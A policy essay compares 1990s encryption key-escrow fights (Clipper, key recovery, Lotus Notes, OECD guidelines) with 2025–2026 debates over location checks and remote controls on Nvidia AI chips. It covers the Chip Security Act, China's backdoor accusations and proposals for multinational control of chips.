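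Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, after Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, had tried it and given feedback. Nvidia published the source code of the program that customers install so they could inspect it, and included attestation to check the integrity of the GPUs. At this stage, Fleet Intelligence was optional software, which Nvidia's security chief had distinguished in 2025 from controls imposed on the user.

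Nvidia was still reluctant to describe it as a way to stop smuggling. When *MIT Technology Review* asked about this in October 2026, Nvidia avoided the question and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing China already had. The magazine published its report on 12 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays it. In the report, Representative Bill Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in his talks with Nvidia, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

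Foster is one lawmaker describing private conversations, and he supports the bill that Nvidia's trade association opposes. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Still, his account is quite believable, because Nvidia had already demonstrated the technology to others. It is less clear what Nvidia supposedly agreed it could do. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than locating chips a smuggler is trying to hide. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

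On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

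This was a large change from Nvidia's earlier claim that it could not track chips, and it came under heavy pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had issued the remote-access rule two weeks earlier. Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from the House in private the day after Nvidia's change, and from the Senate in public two days later. The timing suggests that Nvidia hoped to influence Congress, though it may also have had commercial and legal reasons. The companies in the key-recovery alliance also joined under pressure, and their willingness did not last.

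This time there is at least a working product, Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia says covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is equal to about 2.5% of the nearly 4 million that Nvidia was estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone. Most of those customers presumably joined by choice, so the figure is good evidence that the software can run on many machines, but little evidence that it can catch smugglers.

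The new requirement should reach some of the companies that matter most, such as Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider of the kind it appears to cover. But a shell company that buys chips from a reseller may never describe itself as a neocloud. Nvidia set no start date or penalty when it described the requirement. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a customer that didn't comply, which would seriously hurt a growing cloud company but not a shell company that has already received its order.

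### What the trade associations object to

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act. The group called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that complex, costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips worldwide. It said its members opposed diversion and would work with Congress on other ways to prevent it.

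The feasibility objection was stronger in March than it is now. Fleet Intelligence has since gone into general release, and the June text of the bill allows alternatives to the "on-chip mechanisms" that the SIA objected to. It is still fair to call the checks untested against a determined owner. A good way to test them would be to have an independent team try to fool the software before Commerce makes anything compulsory.

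In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify a chip's location. But the council objects that a government mandate would make the American AI industry look like an instrument of the state, even if customers' fears were unfounded. Flynn also warns that an early 2026 version of the bill might lead to requirements to verify what work a chip was doing, which would worry customers more. The bill's June text dropped the study of such methods.

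Flynn would rather give BIS more money and staff. BIS probably needs both, because somebody has to follow up when a check fails. But location checks would still be needed, since pings did better than inspections in CSET's simulations.

The remaining argument is about trust, and it seems to be the one that defeated key escrow. Congress could examine it more closely this time by asking companies for evidence of orders they have lost or expect to lose. Nvidia's own requirement will also partly test it. If foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence and keep buying from Nvidia, the claim that location checks drive customers away will be harder to defend. Flynn might reply that customers accept a supplier's condition more readily than a government's order. That is probably true, but customers know that Nvidia intends the software for US government audits, which may narrow the difference.

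### Are the incentives better this time?

| | Clipper telephones | Key recovery in 1996 | Location checks on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many makers of encryption | Many makers of encryption | Nvidia and a few rivals |
| Cost to the customer | Over $1,000 per device | Depended on the product | Fleet Intelligence is free |
| Who pays | The buyer, including the government | Companies, and probably their customers | Nvidia for now; perhaps all exporters under a law |
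| Compulsory? | No | Only for companies that wanted to export 56-bit encryption | By Nvidia's rule for non-US neoclouds; more widely if Congress acts |
| Possible reward | Permission to export | Permission to export stronger encryption for two years | Easier approval to buy chips, if Commerce offers it |

The number of suppliers makes the biggest difference. So few companies design the best AI chips that Nvidia can impose a condition on customers that no encryption maker could have imposed in 1993. Nvidia may still hesitate to act alone if customers could switch to an American rival that doesn't impose the same condition. A law covering every American exporter would remove the worry about American rivals, but not about foreign ones.

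Cost should be a minor obstacle. The highest estimate for a network of landmark servers was $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $12.50 per chip a year, or about 0.04% of the price of a $30,000 H100. Customers would also spend some staff time installing the software and dealing with failed checks. Even if the full cost were ten times as high, it would be a small part of the chip's price.

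Lost sales could cost Nvidia far more. Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if somebody later smuggles it into China. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling up to the end of 2025 works out to about 466,000 physical chips, or roughly $14 billion at $30,000 each. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and Nvidia would not necessarily lose that money if smuggling stopped, because other customers might buy the same chips. But whenever Nvidia can make more chips than its lawful customers want, it has a financial reason not to look too hard for smuggling. The makers of encrypted telephones had no comparable reason to resist escrow.

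Honest buyers also have less reason to reject an AI chip with a location check than telephone buyers had to reject Clipper. People bought encrypted telephones for privacy, and a spare key in government hands made the telephones worse at providing it. A cloud company buys AI chips to do calculations, and a location check does not make them any worse at that, though the company may find the check irritating.

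Some sellers may even welcome the checks. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He called Commerce's November licensing rules, which cover Malaysia, "another hurdle" and worried that they treated a whole region as suspect, including customers who had passed background checks. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped them get approved.

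Rudometkin is only one reseller, but his answer suggests how the government could win acceptance. Nvidia can offer the software, but only Commerce can make licences easier to get. If verified buyers waited two weeks for a licence and others waited three months, many honest companies would probably choose verification. Some dishonest ones would too, so Commerce would still need to inspect a sample.

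The 1996 deal shows why Commerce should not reward a promise alone. Companies received permission to export in return for a commitment to develop key recovery, and the government had to judge their progress every six months. Commerce could instead approve a small first shipment of chips, check that their responses come from the right location, and only then approve the rest. A buyer who planned to divert chips might follow the rules during the first shipment, so Commerce would have to keep checking afterwards.

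Operating licences would be much harder for the industry to accept. Customers whose machines stopped because of a licensing mistake would probably blame the chip maker as well as the government. Nvidia has accepted a form of location checking but has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches. Foster said in November that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Companies that might tolerate location checks now have a practical reason to oppose the bill that would make them compulsory, because Foster supports that bill and already wants to go further.

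## Would other countries accept chips with such controls?

The US government needed foreign support for key escrow because encrypted messages cross borders. If a French company wrote to its New York office using a French product without escrow, American officials could not read the messages, whatever rules they set for American products. The key-recovery plan the White House announced in July 1996 therefore relied on other countries to build similar systems. Jarvis and Martin describe the aim as a set of national systems that worked together, each with its own rules for access.

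Negotiators discussed the question at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 29 mostly rich countries. France supported the American proposals, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil-liberties grounds. Britain supported them at first, but the Labour government that took office in 1997 was reluctant.

The result was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997). It says national policies "may allow lawful access" to decrypted data or to keys, but that this does not mean governments should or should not pass laws to obtain it. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, told Jarvis and Martin that the OECD had "explicitly rejected" the American proposal. That may be a fair account of the negotiations, but the text is neutral, which was still a defeat for the United States because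 it wanted an endorsement.

In October 1997 the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring might "prefer remaining in the anonymous off-line world". *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), by the campaign coalition GILC, reported that only a few countries had strong domestic controls on encryption and that the international trend was towards relaxing them.

The guidelines also distinguish keys that keep data secret from keys that only prove identity or integrity. Under the guidelines, the second kind should not be handed over without the holder's consent. A location check is compatible with this rule, because the chip sends out signatures and keeps its private key. The OECD's *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation* (2024) left the guidelines unchanged, and another review is due in 2027.

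### How many alternatives were there?

Opponents of US policy often counted foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 of them from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Industry helped pay for the study, but the paper listed the products so that others could check them.

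A product count is weak evidence of sales. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. Because customers could not measure a product's real strength, they sometimes chose a foreign one that only looked stronger.

The best example of a lost market is European internet banking software. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and by 1998 it had half of that market. But Brokat gained its advantage from the American limits on key length, so its success is little evidence about the effects of escrow. The foreign advertisements that Hoffman and colleagues found also mostly warned of red tape and weak encryption.

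Some evidence suggests that key recovery did separate damage. A committee advising the President reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. Nobody seems to have measured the lost sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Clipper led to "commercial losses" for American companies but gives no figure.

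Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count and found that 546 of 865 products were foreign, and that 44% of the foreign ones were free. They concluded that a compulsory backdoor would mainly catch criminals who were too careless to switch products. They also found that foreign companies rarely mentioned possible NSA backdoors in their marketing, but expected this to change if American policy did. So distrust of American products was not yet much of a selling point, even three years after Edward Snowden's leaks.

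### Lotus Notes in Sweden

Lotus Notes, an e-mail and document program owned by IBM, shows what could happen when a company accepted a compromise. American customers had 64-bit keys, but the export limit was 40 bits. In January 1996 IBM agreed to give the US government part of each key in return for permission to export the 64-bit version. A product description quoted by Cordian (1998) in an online post explains the arrangement:

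1. The program encrypted each message with a 64-bit key.
2. It encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key whose private half the NSA held.
3. It sent the result along with the message, in an extra field.
4. The NSA could decrypt those 24 bits and search for the other 40.

A computer that could search every 40-bit key in two days would need about 92,000 years to search every 64-bit key, so the export version was much safer against everyone except the US government. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said of the deal, "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," according to a summary in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

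Lotus was open about what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the deal, and Kaufman (1996) circulated the company's technical explanation, *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, in the same month. Yet in November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* still presented the arrangement to Swedish readers as news. Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including the 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. At least one person the newspaper quoted had not known about the American access.

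The extra field was not a backdoor under the definition that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses for chips, because Lotus had documented it. That distinction probably would not have reassured a Swedish member of parliament. Publishing the design of a chip control may also fail to inform the people who depend on the chips. A ministry that rents computing from a local cloud company might first learn of the control from a newspaper, unless the seller has to tell customers directly.

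The Swedes did have more to lose than a chip owner would from a location check. The NSA could read their parliament's e-mail, whereas a landmark server shows only how far away a chip could be.

### When several governments want access

If one government gets a key, others will ask why they can't have one. Suppose Lotus had made the same deal with all 29 OECD members. Each message would have carried 29 extra fields, and 29 agencies would have had private keys to protect. If each agency had a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, there would be a 25% chance of at least one loss that year. Giving each government access only to its own residents' messages would reduce the damage, but Sweden and Turkey would both have access to a message between residents of Stockholm and Ankara.

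Britain's dispute with Apple is a real example. By default, Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can give the data to the police. The Record explains that Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps most of the keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In January 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly ordered Apple to maintain the ability to help investigators, using a "technical capability notice". Apple withdrew the feature from Britain instead of building a way around it, according to the American digital-rights group EFF (2025).

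The order apparently reached well beyond that feature. Computer Weekly reported on a tribunal document that described the order as covering all the data Apple's users stored on iCloud. The document was based on "assumed facts", which let the tribunal consider the legal questions without the government confirming those facts.

This time the United States was among the countries that objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

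The dispute is still before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. Apple began a second claim in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the existence of a notice to Apple could be confirmed (Crane, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). A full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. In late November, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple has said that existing users will eventually have to turn it off.

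The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) calls the notice an order to break encryption, while a government spokesperson said it "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it already has. Apple can already read ordinary backups, but for accounts with the extra protection, keeping that ability would presumably mean recovering keys that Apple no longer holds.

The secrecy of Britain's order to Apple may matter to chip buyers as much as the access it demanded. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the Vice President and the Attorney General, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The OECD's non-binding guidelines ask governments to publish their controls on cryptography and the conditions for lawful access, but Britain published neither in this case. A foreign buyer of American chips has to consider that Nvidia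 could also receive a secret order and might not be free to admit it.

Chip controls would create their own version of the jurisdiction problem, and it would be much worse for operating licences than for location checks. Any number of governments can check a chip's location with the same public key, without gaining the power to impersonate the chip. But if a chip in Malaysia needed licences from both Washington and Kuala Lumpur, either government could stop it. A buyer with chips in ten countries might face ten licensing authorities.

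### China and the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, with its performance reduced to satisfy US export rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS, the regulator said American experts had claimed that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely.

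Nvidia denied the Chinese accusation that its AI chips contain a backdoor "kill switch". Its reply included the blog post in which David Reber compared kill switches with Clipper. CPO Magazine, in *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, thought the post was aimed at least as much at American lawmakers. The magazine found no public evidence for the accusation.

There is no evidence that the H20 contained a hidden kill switch, but the Chinese worry about tracking had some basis. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, and the location software that Nvidia demonstrated later that year used security features already built into its GPUs. Tracking therefore needed no special circuit, though this does not mean Nvidia was secretly tracking H20s. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so a Chinese owner had to trust the company about what it might add later.

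China also had older reasons for suspicion. Jarvis and Martin describe NSA documents, leaked by Snowden, about a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Any foreign government that has read them might hesitate to rely on an American company's assurance.

China also wants its own chip industry to grow, and its next steps served that aim. Press reports in September 2025 said the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had reportedly first compared Chinese chips with the Nvidia models China could legally buy. In November, the government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.

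The September order looks mostly like industrial policy, because the speed of a Chinese chip has no bearing on whether an American one is safe. The November rule fits either motive, since a government might reasonably keep foreign hardware out of facilities it pays for. The two motives also reinforce each other. Fear of backdoors helps domestic chip makers, and a domestic supply lets officials reject foreign chips they might otherwise have to accept despite their suspicions.

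China could make the motives easier to tell apart by specifying a test. The regulator could say which firmware it wanted to inspect, or which laboratory's findings it would accept. Security would be a poor explanation if China still blocked the chips after Nvidia passed, but China's suspicion would look more justified if Nvidia refused a reasonable inspection.

Washington could also remove one cause of the dispute by not requiring location checks on chips that Nvidia may legally sell in China. The checks are meant to keep chips out of China, so they have almost no purpose on these chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act lets requirements vary between regions, so the Commerce Department could exempt them.

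### What would other buyers do?

China's reaction is a poor guide to how other countries would react, because few of them have a large chip industry to protect. According to CSIS, governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for suppliers with less American oversight. It compares chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have all reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about American control through its software.

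The comparison with fighter jets is useful for a kill switch but weak for a location check. A country that depends on a jet in a war has to worry that the seller might disable it. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced the three countries, so it is hard to say how much the software mattered.

European governments have disagreed about backdoors. Schneier and colleagues noted in 2016 that Germany and the Netherlands had publicly rejected them in encryption products, while Britain and France were interested in requiring them. A government may also view a chip that reports its location differently from encryption.

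Recent deals and rules in the Gulf and Southeast Asia suggest that buyers there will accept considerable supervision to get American chips. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved large chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements apply to the companies and do not mean that either country has accepted a control inside the chip. But a company that already reports to Washington on how it protects its chips seems unlikely to refuse new ones over a signed ping. An operating licence would be harder to accept, because a national AI project could stop during a diplomatic quarrel.

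### Could they buy something else?

In the 1990s, a buyer who distrusted American encryption could download a substitute, and development of the programs could easily move to another country. Schneier and colleagues give the example of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. Other programmers copied the code and continued developing it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

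Nobody can copy an advanced chip the way they can copy encryption software. According to CSIS, designing a chip for the newest factories costs more than $700 million, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips in 2023. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from distrust of American chips. But those companies would probably also need TSMC to make their chips, and none yet sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best products in large numbers.

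China is the more serious alternative. While lobbying for permission to sell the H20, Nvidia has argued that Huawei already offers chips of similar capability. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but by commonly cited specifications, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, can do about five times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H20. It can do only about three-quarters as many as an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since surpassed. To match the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s, a buyer would need about 13,300 of Huawei's chips and more electricity, and would have to adapt software written for Nvidia.

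Smuggling is better evidence of what Chinese buyers think. They probably wouldn't have relied on smuggled chips for perhaps a third of the country's AI computing capacity if they could have bought enough equally good chips at home.

Huawei's supply also depended partly on foreign factories. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. As long as China is short of AI chips, each chip Huawei exports to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia leaves one fewer for Chinese companies.

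Foreign buyers are therefore much less free to refuse than they were in the 1990s, at least for the most demanding work. They can still divide their purchases. A government might run its most sensitive systems on slower Chinese chips or older American ones, and use Nvidia's latest for everything else.

Other countries will probably find it easier to refuse chips with such controls over time. Location checks in firmware could arrive while Nvidia still has a large lead, but strongly protected hardware locks, which foreign governments have most reason to reject, might not be widespread until the 2030s. By then, Chinese factories may be able to supply many more buyers.

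### Control by several states

Sharing control is another way to win acceptance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to set a flexHEG's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a "quorum of states", meaning an agreed minimum number of them. The states could, for example, require joint approval for a very large training run. All of them could examine the design and monitor the factories that made the devices.

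Petrie and colleagues also describe a reason for the weaker states to join. A leading country could let one of its AI models run on flexHEGs in another country, which could use the model privately and permanently but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Clipper offered foreign governments no comparable benefit.

Joint control works only if each state trusts hardware that a rival may have designed or made. Each side would have to check at least the following:

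| What to check | What a state might fear | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | A hidden function that helps the designer's country | Engineers from every state examine it |
| Finished chips | Circuits that the factory added | Each state picks chips at random and compares scans with the design |
| Private keys | Copies kept by the maker | The device generates its own key while all sides watch |
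| Firmware and rules | A change that one state slipped in | Every state approves updates and compares fingerprints |
| Installation | A connection that bypasses the control | Joint inspections and seals |
| Undeclared chips | A secret data centre | Intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers |

The second check is expensive because a detailed scan would probably destroy the chip. Scanning 300 chips that cost $30,000 each would use up $9 million of hardware. Engineers also still lack a practical method for this check.

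The states could avoid some of this by trusting the chip less. Baker and colleagues describe devices outside the chip that record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. These devices are simpler than an AI chip, and engineers from both sides would vet them. Some versions could be added to machines already in use. To protect commercial and military secrets, the recordings would go to a small group of computers that both sides physically guard. Those computers would report whether the chips' work matched what the owner had declared.

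This still leaves the last row of the table, where a country could obey every rule in its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine technical checks with three that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A state that makes its own chips would be especially hard to check, because no foreign exporter would have a record of them.

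Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, so that no state could shut down another's chips on its own. But if flexHEGs also needed regular firmware updates to keep working, and the United States and China both had to sign each update, either could still stop every chip in the system by refusing. A safer rule would let the chips keep running the last version both had signed, although known security flaws might then go unrepaired during a dispute.

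A treaty between rivals would also do little about smuggling into China, since the Chinese government has no interest in keeping the chips out. The useful partners for export controls are the countries the chips pass through. Malaysia, for example, could run its own landmark servers, verify the same signed replies as the United States, and send its own inspectors when a check failed. Stewart Baker had a similar idea for escrow, with each country keeping its own keys, but here no government would need a copy of any secret. A Malaysian official might warn a local smuggler before an inspection, but the American server would have recorded the same failed check, so Washington could at least ask what the inspectors had found.
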